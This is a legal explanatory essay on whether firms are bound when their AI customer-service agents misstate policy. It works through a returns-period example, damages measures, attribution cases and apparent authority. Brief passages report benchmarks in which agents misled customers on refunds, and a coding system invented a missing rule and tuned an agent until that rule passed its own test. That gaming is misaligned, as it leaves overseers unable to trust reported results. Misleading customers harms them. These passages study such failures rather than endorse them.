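# Which prevails when an AI agent's statements conflict with its firm's policy

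## The three texts that can conflict, and what a court can award

Companies use AI agents to answer customers' questions about prices, refunds and subscriptions. These agents are programs built on large language models that can hold a conversation and act in business systems. Sometimes an agent tells a customer something that contradicts the company's published terms. If the customer and the company then go to court over money, the court has to decide whether the company must honour the agent's statement or the published terms. Most of the rules for that decision were developed for human clerks and sales staff. The rules come from several branches of law, so they depend on different facts and can lead to different amounts of money.

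The mistakes are often mundane. In July 2026 Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, suspended its AI agent after the agent confirmed a wrong price to a customer who had questioned an increase. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, traced the error to an email in which the company meant to announce that 48 rolls would cost $69.50, up from $66, but typed 24 rolls instead.

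The running example is a simpler case. A shop's terms allow returns for 30 days, but its AI agent tells a customer that she has 60. On day 45 she asks for a refund on a camera that cost £400 and would now sell for £250 second-hand. The camera works and she has changed her mind, so her statutory rights over faulty goods do not help her. In version A, the agent tells her she has 60 days before she buys the camera. In version B, it tells her on day 20, when she is thinking of returning the camera, and she waits because of that answer.

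### Official terms, operating instructions and the agent's statement

Three texts bear on her refund. The official terms are the policy the firm has published or put in its contract, here the 30-day clause. The operating instructions are what the firm tells the agent to do and say, usually in a prompt. The agent's statement is what the agent told her. She has read the agent's statement and could have looked up the official terms, but she normally cannot see the operating instructions.

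If an agent tells a customer that the return period is 60 days when the firm's terms allow 30, it may have disobeyed a prompt that gave the correct period. But it may also have followed its prompt, if someone at the shop had left an old 60-day promotion there. An agent can also give the correct period by disobeying its prompt, for example if the prompt gives 60 days but the agent checks the returns page and tells the customer 30.

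Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, built a conflict of this kind into a test of 19 models in simulated companies. A customer wanted a refund that the refund policy did not allow. The agent's operating instructions prohibited it from ever telling a customer that the firm had denied a refund, and required it to reply that the request was with Finance for review. Nobody had sent anything to Finance, so an agent that obeyed misled the customer. Sadon and colleagues graded that reply as wrong, which meant an agent had to break its instructions to answer correctly. The task was one of six on refunds and orders. Across those six, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs while Claude Opus 5.5 had 12, although both had a violation rate of 22% over the whole benchmark. A firm therefore learns little from the overall rate about how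 a model will handle refunds.

An accurate statement can break the rules too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training customer support agents, gives the example of an agent that correctly tells an invited friend the referrer's bonus after looking it up, although its disclosure rules forbid sharing it. The training method therefore scores factual support and compliance with the rules separately. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, instead puts misstating a policy under the same heading as skipping a step in the agent's instructions, which works as long as the instructions and policy agree.

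Instructions may also contain conditions that a customer could not guess. In a simulated shop in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer had bought a defective product 16 days earlier, within a 30-day window, and had passed the identity check. Internal rules still barred a direct refund because her profile carried risk flags. The agent reasoned that it should mention a specialised review but not disclose the flags.

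These gaps can arise without anyone intending them. Firms increasingly use AI coding systems to build customer-service agents, and *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems recover a firm's rules from handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets and a simulated client. Agents built by the best system passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for reference agents built by an expert who had the true rules. On the largest set of records, in banking, the systems opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files. One system could not find a document that the records cited, so it invented the rule and tuned its agent until the invented rule passed the system's own test. Such an agent can give a customer a made-up policy while following its instructions exactly. The problem is probably worse in real firms, because the benchmark ensured that every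 rule could be recovered from some source, and a real firm's sources may be incomplete.

An agent's statements can also drift from the firm's policy after launch. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents that carry memories from one case to the next, describes an agent that remembers granting a seven-day no-reason return and extends it to used or damaged goods. Drift can also go against the customer. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, warns firms about an agent that overlooks an extended returns period in their own terms. In that case, the customer will want to hold the firm to the official text. Disputes in which the agent was more generous than the terms are harder, and most of the law below concerns them.

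### Firm, agent and customer

Agency law is the law of acting through others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is part of a series of treatises that American courts often cite but are not bound to follow. It calls the person on whose behalf someone acts the principal, the one who acts the agent, and the outsider they deal with the third party. Here the shop is the principal and the customer is the third party. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, describes the agent as the principal's "interface" with others. That word fits a chatbot well, but the textbook excludes computer programs from the legal category of agent, so whether the shop is responsible for the chatbot's statements must be argued separately.

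Under the Restatement, an agent owes the principal a duty to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. The customer is not a party to that duty. If a human clerk promises 60 days against orders, the shop has a complaint against the clerk, but that complaint does not settle what the shop owes the customer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on chatbots and apparent authority, also points out that consumers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one when they rely on it.

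### Contract, tort and equity

Contract law deals with obligations that people choose to take on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) stresses that liability for breaking them is strict, so with a few narrow exceptions, someone who breaks a contractual promise must pay even if they took every reasonable care to keep it. But courts generally enforce a promise only if there was consideration, meaning that each side gave its promise or performance in exchange for the other's. In version A the customer can argue that she paid £400 for a camera with 60 days to return it. In version B she had already paid when the agent spoke, and she gave nothing new for the extra month.

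Tort law covers wrongs that don't depend on a promise, and it usually requires fault. The relevant tort is negligent misrepresentation, which a firm commits when it fails to take reasonable care to give people accurate information and someone loses money by relying on what it said. A shop that tested its agent thoroughly and read the transcripts every week therefore has a defence to the tort claim, but that diligence is no defence to a contract claim if the 60 days became part of the contract.

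Equity is harder to define. It began in separate English courts that could soften the results of the ordinary ones, and the two systems have now almost completely merged. Smith (2020), in *Equity as Meta-Law*, argues that much of equity still has the distinct function of supplementing and sometimes overriding the results of the ordinary rules, for instance when an opportunist misuses them. Suppose that under the ordinary rules the written 30 days governs the sale. The customer could argue in equity that the shop should not profit from its deadline after its own agent told her she could let it pass.

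### How the dispute can end

If the 60 days became a term of the sale, the shop has to take the camera back and repay £400, or pay damages for refusing. A court could instead keep the 30-day term and order damages for the harm the false statement caused. The amount is calculated differently in each case, as the next part explains.

Estoppel is a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. Where it applies, the official terms don't change, but the firm cannot enforce the deadline against this customer. For a customer who acts on day 45, that can have the same effect as a 60-day term.

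A court or regulator may also order the firm to stop making the statement. That order protects later customers but doesn't by itself compensate this one. The Competition and Markets Authority treats a firm as responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. It also warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possible compensation for affected consumers. Few people will sue over a camera, so many firms are likely to worry more about the regulator than about lawsuits.

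Finally, nothing may happen. The official terms prevail, and the customer keeps a camera worth £250.

### What the customer gets in each version

*Compensation for Harm to Economic Interests*, a chapter in a textbook on damages, states the principle that contract and tort share: damages should put the claimant in the position she would have been in without the wrong. In contract the wrong is the broken promise, so the court awards enough money to put the customer where she would be had the statement been true or the promise kept. This is called the expectation measure. Tort instead treats the agent's misleading statement itself as the wrong, and the reliance measure gives her enough money to put her where she would be had she never heard it.

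Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a teaching text that reprints the American Restatement of contract law, shows how much expectation loss and reliance loss can differ. A builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work would cost him $90,000. If the owner cancels before the builder has done anything, the builder's expectation loss is his lost profit of $10,000, and his reliance loss is zero. If the owner cancels after the builder has spent $60,000, with nothing paid and nothing to salvage, his expectation loss is $70,000 and his reliance loss is $60,000.

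Under the formula in the same text, the expectation measure is the value of the performance the injured party did not get, plus any other loss, minus whatever she saved by not having to perform her own side. In the camera example, she did not get a £400 refund, but she saved £250 by keeping the camera instead of handing it back. With no other losses, the award is £150, which is also how much better off she would be with the refund than with a refusal.

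The reliance measure needs a fact that the expectation measure can ignore, namely what she would have done without the agent's statement.

| Version | Measure, and what she would have done | Where she should be | Where she is | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expectation | £400 in cash | Camera worth £250 | £150 |
| A | Reliance: would not have bought on 30-day terms | £400 in cash | Camera worth £250 | £150 |
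| A | Reliance: would have bought anyway and kept the camera past day 30 | Camera worth £250 | Camera worth £250 | Nothing |
| A | Reliance: would have bought it from a rival that really gave 60 days | £400 in cash | Camera worth £250 | £150 |
| B | Expectation | £400 in cash | Camera worth £250 | £150 |
| B | Reliance: would have returned it by day 30 | £400 in cash | Camera worth £250 | £150 |

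In version A, the choice between contract and tort can therefore decide the amount awarded. A customer who needed a camera that week and would have accepted any returns policy has lost only the promise, and only the expectation measure compensates for that. The fourth row includes the rival shop because people rely on a promise by passing up other opportunities as well as by spending money, as Fuller and Perdue (1936) pointed out in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, the classic statement of these measures. They left open whether courts should always compensate for such lost opportunities, since causation and foreseeability can be obstacles.

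Version B is a lost chance of this sort. On day 20 she had ten days left and a camera she was inclined to return. Had the agent given her the correct deadline, or no answer, she would have sent it back and got her £400 back. Both measures come to £150, so the dispute in version B is over whether she has a claim, given that she paid nothing for the extra time. She has to show that she would have returned the camera before day 30, because if she decided against it only on day 40, the agent's answer caused her no loss.

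Fuller and Perdue thought that someone who has relied on a promise has a more pressing case than someone who is merely disappointed. They found it "queer" to speak of compensating a person for something he never had. Their ranking matters more as the agent's promise gets bigger. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good. In an invented example of such a case, the chatbot offers $20,000 for a car worth $17,000, the owner accepts, and the dealer backs out the next morning. The owner would get $3,000 under the expectation measure, but nothing under the reliance measure unless he had turned away another buyer or spent money getting the car ready in the meantime. Under the Restatement of contract law, a court that enforces a promise only because someone relied on it may limit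 the award to the reliance loss.

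## Whether the agent's words count as the firm's own

To get anything from the shop, the customer first has to show that the chatbot's statement about the 60 days counts as the shop's own. This step, called attribution, settles only who made the statement. A court can find that the shop told her she had 60 days and still rule that it need not take the camera back, because the statement was not a promise or because she never relied on it.

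One way to count the agent's words as the shop's own is to treat the agent as a tool. The shop then speaks through it as it would through a sign on the counter. The customer has to prove that the agent gave the answer, usually with a screenshot, and that the shop had set it up to answer such questions. She does not have to prove that anybody allowed the agent to offer 60 days. A sign with a printer's error still counts as the shop's statement, and the shop can take the error up with the printer.

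The other way is to treat the AI agent as the shop's representative, like a clerk. The customer must then show that the shop authorised the agent to grant 60 days, or that the shop's own conduct led her to reasonably believe it had done so (apparent authority, covered in the next part). The shop can argue in its defence that the agent exceeded its authority. But anyone who takes this view must also explain why rules about people should extend to software, which Kleinberger's textbook leaves out of the category of agent. The view also would not help a firm much in tort, because employers are generally liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers in the course of their work.

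Courts treated computers as tools of the firms using them long before chatbots. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held an insurer to its computer's mistake. Bockhorst, who lived in Kansas, had let his car insurance lapse. He paid the premium after having an accident, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. When someone claimed more than $10,000 over the accident, State Farm asked for a declaration that it was not liable on the policy, but the court refused. It reasoned that a computer works only on the information and directions people give it, so State Farm's staff, who knew about the accident, were responsible for the error.

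That reasoning fits an insurer's renewal program better than it fits a language model. Nobody at the shop wrote the sentence about 60 days, and it may not have resulted from any employee's mistake. In the chatbot decisions, attribution rests on other facts, mainly that the firm chose to deploy the system and could control it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known of them is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, which excluded claims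 made after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee pointed out the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, and paragraph 25 of its reasons lists what Moffatt had to show:

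- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the representation negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

The first two elements were easy to establish. The duty arose from the relationship between a company and its consumer, and the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own web page.

The tribunal addressed attribution in paragraph 27. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a customer read it on a static page or got it from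 a chatbot. This is a plain statement of the tool view, and the tribunal did not ask what the chatbot had authority to say.

The tribunal's reasoning on negligence, in paragraph 28, is thin. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but it had no evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested, because Air Canada supplied none. It relied instead on the airline's failure to explain why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot and why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A firm that presented test results and a record of corrections would have had a real argument that it took reasonable care.

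In paragraph 29, the tribunal found that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot because they had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. In paragraph 30, it accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare, because they had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and persistently pursued the refund afterwards.

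Paragraph 31 matters most for a conflict between an agent's statement and official terms, but it is easy to read too much into. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out an airline's fares and conditions, but described it without producing the relevant part. The tribunal held that a party cannot prove a contractual defence without producing the contract, so this defence failed for lack of evidence. The tribunal did not decide whether the official terms would have prevailed over the chatbot. It compared two statements on the same website, neither of which had been shown to be part of the contract. Some tariffs do override what staff tell customers, as a later part explains, so Air Canada might have won if it had produced the relevant part of its tariff.

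The tribunal put the bereavement fare at $380 each way, the figure Moffatt said an employee had given by telephone. Air Canada was best placed to know the fare but offered no other figure. After allowing for taxes and charges, the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the order to $812.02. By the tribunal's own figures, the damages are $20 too low because of two addition errors. It totalled the outbound bereavement fare at $474.23 when the parts come to $464.23, and the two tickets at $1,630.36 when they come to $1,640.36.

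The tribunal set out to apply the reliance measure, but the $650.88 it awarded is the difference between what Moffatt paid and what they would have paid had the chatbot been right, which is the expectation measure. Both measures give the same amount if a correctly informed Moffatt would have obtained the reduced fare before flying. That is plausible, since the linked page ruled out only claims made after travel, but the tribunal made no such finding. It found that Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at full fare, but did not consider what they would have done instead.

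### The Hamm judgment

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, discussed attribution much more fully in its judgment of 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, over the chatbot on its website. In April 2025, when asked directly, the chatbot said that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again in different words, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and then in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

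The firm's published material was correct, and its website had never called the directors specialists. The firm said its contractor had given the chatbot only the website's text and frequently asked questions, and nobody claimed that these contained the error. The chatbot had made up the qualification. According to the summary in CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court held that the firm would be responsible even if the chatbot had worked only from correct data.

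The claim rested on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial practices, so the court had to decide whether the chatbot's answers were the firm's conduct in promoting its services. Aesthetify argued that they were not, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, no human had decided on any particular answer, and nobody could establish what had caused the answers in question. The court replied that the relevant human decision was to deploy the chatbot in that form. It relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which had treated contract documents generated by a website as the company's act even though the software produced each one without a human. The Hamm court conceded that the older program may have assembled text that people had written in advance, which the chatbot perhaps did not,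 but thought the difference immaterial.

The court concluded that Aesthetify had decisive influence over how its chatbot communicated, and based this on what the firm did after the association's warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then had an instruction added to the prompt to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter added to remove the word from the output. After these changes, the chatbot stopped giving the false answers.

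A firm may find it unfair that its repair became evidence against it. The inference also goes a little too far, because being able to block one word after a complaint does not show that a firm can foresee every error in advance. But the court also reasoned that, even if liability depended on a failure to take precautions, the firm should have made sure before launch that the agent correctly answered whether the doctors were specialists, since patients were bound to ask. A shop could expect the same reasoning about its returns period, which must be among the first things customers ask about.

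Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them, so the answers could not have influenced anyone's decision. The court rejected this because it knew of no general experience that consumers behave this way. It thought that many trust a computer's answer more because they regard machines as less error-prone than people. It added that a firm expecting its customers to distrust a chatbot would hardly have installed one. The court cited no study on what consumers believe, but its last point is strong against any firm that invites customers to ask its agent and later argues that they should not have believed it. The questions in this case were neutral, and the court left open whether leading questions would change the result, which a later part discusses.

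The court ordered the firm to stop making the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The association did not have to prove that the firm had been careless or that any patient had lost money, and no patient received compensation. DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German decisions as signs that courts are in effect holding firms strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. That is right about the Hamm court's order to stop. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal found negligence before awarding money, though on little evidence.

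The Hamm judgment is not final. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions were new, and DLA Piper described the case as on appeal in June 2026. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article for insurance brokers, still cited Hamm as the authority at the end of November, and no ruling from the higher court had been reported by then.

### The Hangzhou decision

A Chinese court reached what looks like the opposite result. The fullest account is Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a newspaper report on the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. In June 2025 a man used a general-purpose AI app to ask about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it turned out to be wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information,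 the app admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company behind the app there for 9,999 yuan.

The promise failed first. In Chinese law a promise binds only if it is a declaration of intent, meaning an expression of the will to be legally bound. The court gave four reasons why the app's offer was not the company's declaration:

1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
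2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its intentions.
3. Neither common understanding nor commercial custom gave the user grounds for reasonable reliance on a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever announced that it would be bound by what the model generated.

That left a claim in tort for the false information. The court classed the app as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply and the user had to prove fault. The court held that the company had to screen strictly for content the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy, but did not have to guarantee that every answer was right. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented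 generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, so the court found no fault. It also found no evidence that the user had missed an application or spent anything, and no sign that the false campus had influenced his choices. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), which carries a law firm's analysis. Some accounts nevertheless date the decision to January 2026.

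### How far the decisions conflict

Differences in the facts explain much of the conflict. Air Canada and Aesthetify had each put a chatbot on its own website to tell customers about its own business. The Hangzhou company offered a general-purpose assistant, and the user was asking it about an unrelated university. The app was not stating a customer policy, and there is no sign that the company had a compensation scheme for it to misdescribe. The distinction is not perfect, since an offer of 100,000 yuan does concern the company's own money. But the court's second and fourth reasons depend on what the company had done, and a shop that invites customers to ask its agent about returns has done something quite different, because it is using the agent to convey its terms.

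The first reason, that the Hangzhou app is not a legal person, applies equally to the shop's agent. It rules out treating the agent as the shop's representative, but the shop could still use the agent as a tool for making promises, just as shops use signs, which are not legal persons either. That is presumably why the court went on to ask whether the company had used the model as a tool.

The Hangzhou court and the Canadian tribunal asked similar questions about fault but received different evidence. The Chinese company proved that it had given warnings and taken technical measures, while Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about its chatbot. Moffatt also had stronger evidence of loss, having paid for two flights, while the Hangzhou user could show none. With the same evidence, Moffatt might well have won in Hangzhou, and the Hangzhou user would probably have lost in British Columbia.

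The courts disagree about how much people trust chatbots. The Hangzhou court reasoned, against the user, that society does not yet regard a chatbot's promise as something to rely on. The head of one of the court's divisions, commenting alongside Song and Wu's report, urged the public to treat generative AI as an aid for writing and searching and to verify what it produces. The Hamm court thought that many consumers trust a machine more than they would a person. The setting explains part of the difference, because the Hamm case concerned a clinic's own chatbot, which should be able to identify the clinic's doctors correctly. But the Hamm court's reasoning about trust in machines is not limited to clinics, and the Hangzhou court's view is much more favorable to a firm that puts a warning under its chat window.

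The provider of a general-purpose system can still be held responsible for what the system says. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the regional court in Aachen issued an interim injunction in a case about false claims that Google's AI mode had made about a senior hospital doctor. Those claims were assertions of fact, whereas the Hangzhou offer was a promise. A promise is harder to attribute to a firm because a court has to find that the firm committed itself, while a false assertion can mislead people whether or not anyone meant to be bound by it. The sentence "you have 60 days to return it" can be read as either, so the customer may find it easier to establish that the shop misinformed her than that it agreed to 60 days. None of the three decisions enforced a chatbot's statement as a contract.

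### Statutes on attribution

Several statutes and model laws deal with attribution directly, and they mostly adopt the tool view. The most explicit comes from the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), whose Model Law on Automated Contracting offers a text for states to enact. It binds nobody until they do. It covers systems that form or perform contracts, including by negotiating or modifying them, so it could reach both versions of the camera dispute. Article 7 contains four rules:

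1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. The fact that the outcome was unexpected is not enough, on its own, to defeat attribution.
4. Other law decides what follows from attribution, including any liability.

UNCITRAL's official guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The Hangzhou court began from the same premise and concluded that the promise was not the company's, but the guide concludes that the output must belong to some person because it cannot belong to the system. Under the guide, courts identify that person by looking for the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary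 in the trade or between the parties.

In the camera case, all of this suggests that the agent's words count as the shop's. It does not matter if another company hosts the agent, because the Model Law leaves the shop's claims against its supplier to other law. The Hangzhou case is harder because, although the company deployed and controlled the app, the man looking up a university was using it for his own purpose. A court applying the second rule could find that the company never used the app for the purpose of promising compensation, and so reach the Hangzhou result without disputing that software is a tool.

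The drafters also considered a rule for determining what a firm intends when its system acts without human review. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the firm put it into operation. They left the matter to judges, who will still have to decide, in a country that enacts article 7, whether 60 days was a commitment or a mistake. An optional article 8 deals with customers who should have known that the firm did not expect what its system did.

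The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), an American model statute, covers contracts made by machines. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may prove in any manner. Under the official comment, what a person's "electronic agent" does counts as the person's own act. An electronic agent in this statute is any program that acts or responds without a human reviewing it. The comment calls it a tool, and it is not an agent in the sense of agency law. Even after a record is attributed to a person, its effect depends on its context and the surrounding circumstances, according to the version of section 9 in Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes*.

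Section 14 adds that an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual or another electronic agent even if no human knew of the resulting terms. That answers the objection the shop might raise that nobody there saw the chat, but it does not settle whether 30 days or 60 applies. In Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, the section's third rule leaves the terms of the contract to the substantive law that applies to it, so ordinary contract law still has to decide what the parties agreed.

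Proskauer points to a weakness in how the statute treats intention. According to the official comment on section 14, the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. This assumes that the programmer and the user want much the same thing, but when a shop buys an AI agent, a vendor has done most of the programming and the shop has written a prompt. Under another comment, whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no volition of its own. Proskauer wonders how long that will hold as systems become more autonomous. For a shop's returns desk the worry seems premature, because the shop chose the agent, gave it the job and profits from it. Those are good reasons to attribute the agent's words to the shop, whether or not the software has anything like a will.

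The federal E-SIGN statute also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, but only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute gives no test for attribution.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper. The statute does not create a claim, so a customer must still prove negligent misrepresentation or some other wrong. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the extent to which others were at fault. In a Californian version of *Moffatt*, the airline could not argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it could still argue that Moffatt should have followed the link.

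## What the agent has authority to commit the firm to

If a court accepts that the chatbot's statement about 60 days counts as the shop's own, it must then decide whether that statement can bind the shop. When a human clerk makes the promise, the answer depends on the clerk's authority, meaning the power to change the firm's legal position. Scholars disagree about whether the rules on authority should also apply to software.

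### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The authority is express if the principal spelled out the action, and implied if a reasonable agent would infer it from the task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who, at 3 p.m., asks an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no budget.

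Because it is hard to say what a chatbot believes, a court could ask instead what a reasonable clerk would have understood from the same operating instructions. If the prompt still contains the old 60-day promotion, the shop expressly authorised 60 days, even if its published terms differ. A prompt to do whatever it takes to keep a customer happy arguably implies some power to relax a deadline. A firm may later regret granting wide discretion, but as Desai and Riedl note, it must accept any reasonable use of that discretion. In many courts, a customer who sues can demand the prompt, which may be her best evidence.

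### Apparent authority

Now suppose the prompt forbids the agent to vary the returns period. The agent has no actual authority to grant 60 days, so the customer has to rely on apparent authority. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the outsider's. Sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the Restatement require three things:

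1. The firm indicated, by words or conduct, that the agent had authority. The Restatement calls this a manifestation.
2. The customer believed that the agent had authority, and her belief is traceable to what the firm said or did.
3. Her belief was reasonable.

English courts apply much the same test, and also require that the customer acted on the belief.

A firm can give an agent authority to commit it by putting the agent in a role that people generally take to carry that authority, even if the firm has said nothing about the agent's powers. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) suggest in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* that a link inviting customers to bring problems with their orders to a "Customer Smart Assistant" might be enough for a customer to treat the answers as the company's.

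The second requirement protects firms from impostors. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes an English dispute in which the buyer of aircraft engines paid a fraudster instead of the seller. The court found that the fraudster had no apparent authority, because such authority requires a representation by the principal. By the same reasoning, a shopper who gets a 60-day promise from a chatbot on a fake copy of the shop's website has no claim against the real shop.

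The customer can reasonably rely on a 60-day returns period without checking with head office, because 60 days is a normal period. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), the English Court of Appeal recently confirmed that an outsider must make inquiries only if they have reason to believe that the agent lacks authority.

The customer may have thought that the agent could grant her 60 days, or only that it could tell her the shop's returns period. Most people would expect a returns desk to have the power to state the period, but they might doubt that it could grant her 60 days. In the camera example, she only needs the agent to have the power to state the period, because she asked how long she had and did not ask for a favour.

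In *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus* (2019), the High Court distinguished "transactional" authority, to make a deal, from "conduit" authority, to pass on someone else's decision. A businessman had relied on a letter in which his bank appeared to write off £3 million of debt in return for the proceeds of a property sale. The judge found that the bank's relationship manager had fabricated the letter. The bank had never presented the manager as able to write off debts or announce that others had done so. Two managers had signed all its earlier loan offers, and the customer knew that head office in Cyprus had to approve large changes. A shop that lets its chatbot answer every question about returns on its own is in a much weaker position than that bank.

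### Secret limits and visible ones

The ban in the prompt does not reduce the agent's apparent authority, because the customer's belief depends on what the shop showed her. Desai and Riedl explain that if secret limits counted, a firm could keep the profitable deals its agents made and disown the rest, and outsiders could never rely on an agent. Section 2.06 of the Restatement applies the same idea even where the outsider doesn't know that there is a principal. The principal cannot use private instructions to cut the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have expected had the principal been known.

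Apparent authority can continue after the firm withdraws the agent's actual authority. Under section 3.11, it lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. If the shop deletes a 60-day promotion from the agent's prompt on Monday but leaves the banner on its home page, a customer who sees the banner on Tuesday can still reasonably believe an agent that confirms the promotion.

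If the ban is secret, the camera customer should succeed on authority in both versions, but the lack of consideration is still a problem in version B.

The result may change if the shop puts a notice beside the chat window saying "This assistant cannot change our returns policy." In the House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986), Lord Keith held that an agent's position can never give it apparent authority for a type of transaction that the outsider knows it has no authority to make. A customer who has read the notice therefore cannot argue that the agent granted her 60 days, but she can still argue that it told her the policy was 60 days. The notice even helps her a little, because a customer who knows the assistant cannot change the policy has reason to think that it is stating the existing one.

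The shop would need a blunter notice to defeat that argument, for example that the assistant may be wrong about returns and only the returns page counts. Helms and colleagues recommend telling customers that a chatbot cannot bind the company, but they concede that warnings about false answers may undermine the point of having one. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* goes further and argues that boilerplate disclaimers should not protect a firm that presents its chatbot as an official channel. That overstates current law, because an outsider's knowledge of a limit on authority has always mattered. The argument is more persuasive for notices that customers are unlikely to read. The next part covers contract clauses that deny staff any power to vary the contract.

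### Agents that vouch for themselves

Chatbots can also make claims about their own powers, such as "I've checked, and I'm able to approve 60 days for you." Under agency law, that sentence adds nothing to the customer's case. According to the US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent.

The leading English authority is *Armagas*, which arose from a fraud. In 1980 a group of Danish shipowners agreed to buy a gas carrier from Mundogas, but only if Mundogas would charter it back for three years. Mundogas's chartering manager, Magelssen, had no authority to agree to that, and the buyers did not think a chartering manager would have it. A broker told them that Magelssen had obtained special approval. In fact the broker had promised Magelssen a share in the ship, and Magelssen signed a charter at a minimum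 of $350,000 a month without Mundogas's knowledge. The freight market then fell, Mundogas handed the ship back in 1982, and the buyers' company sued on the charter.

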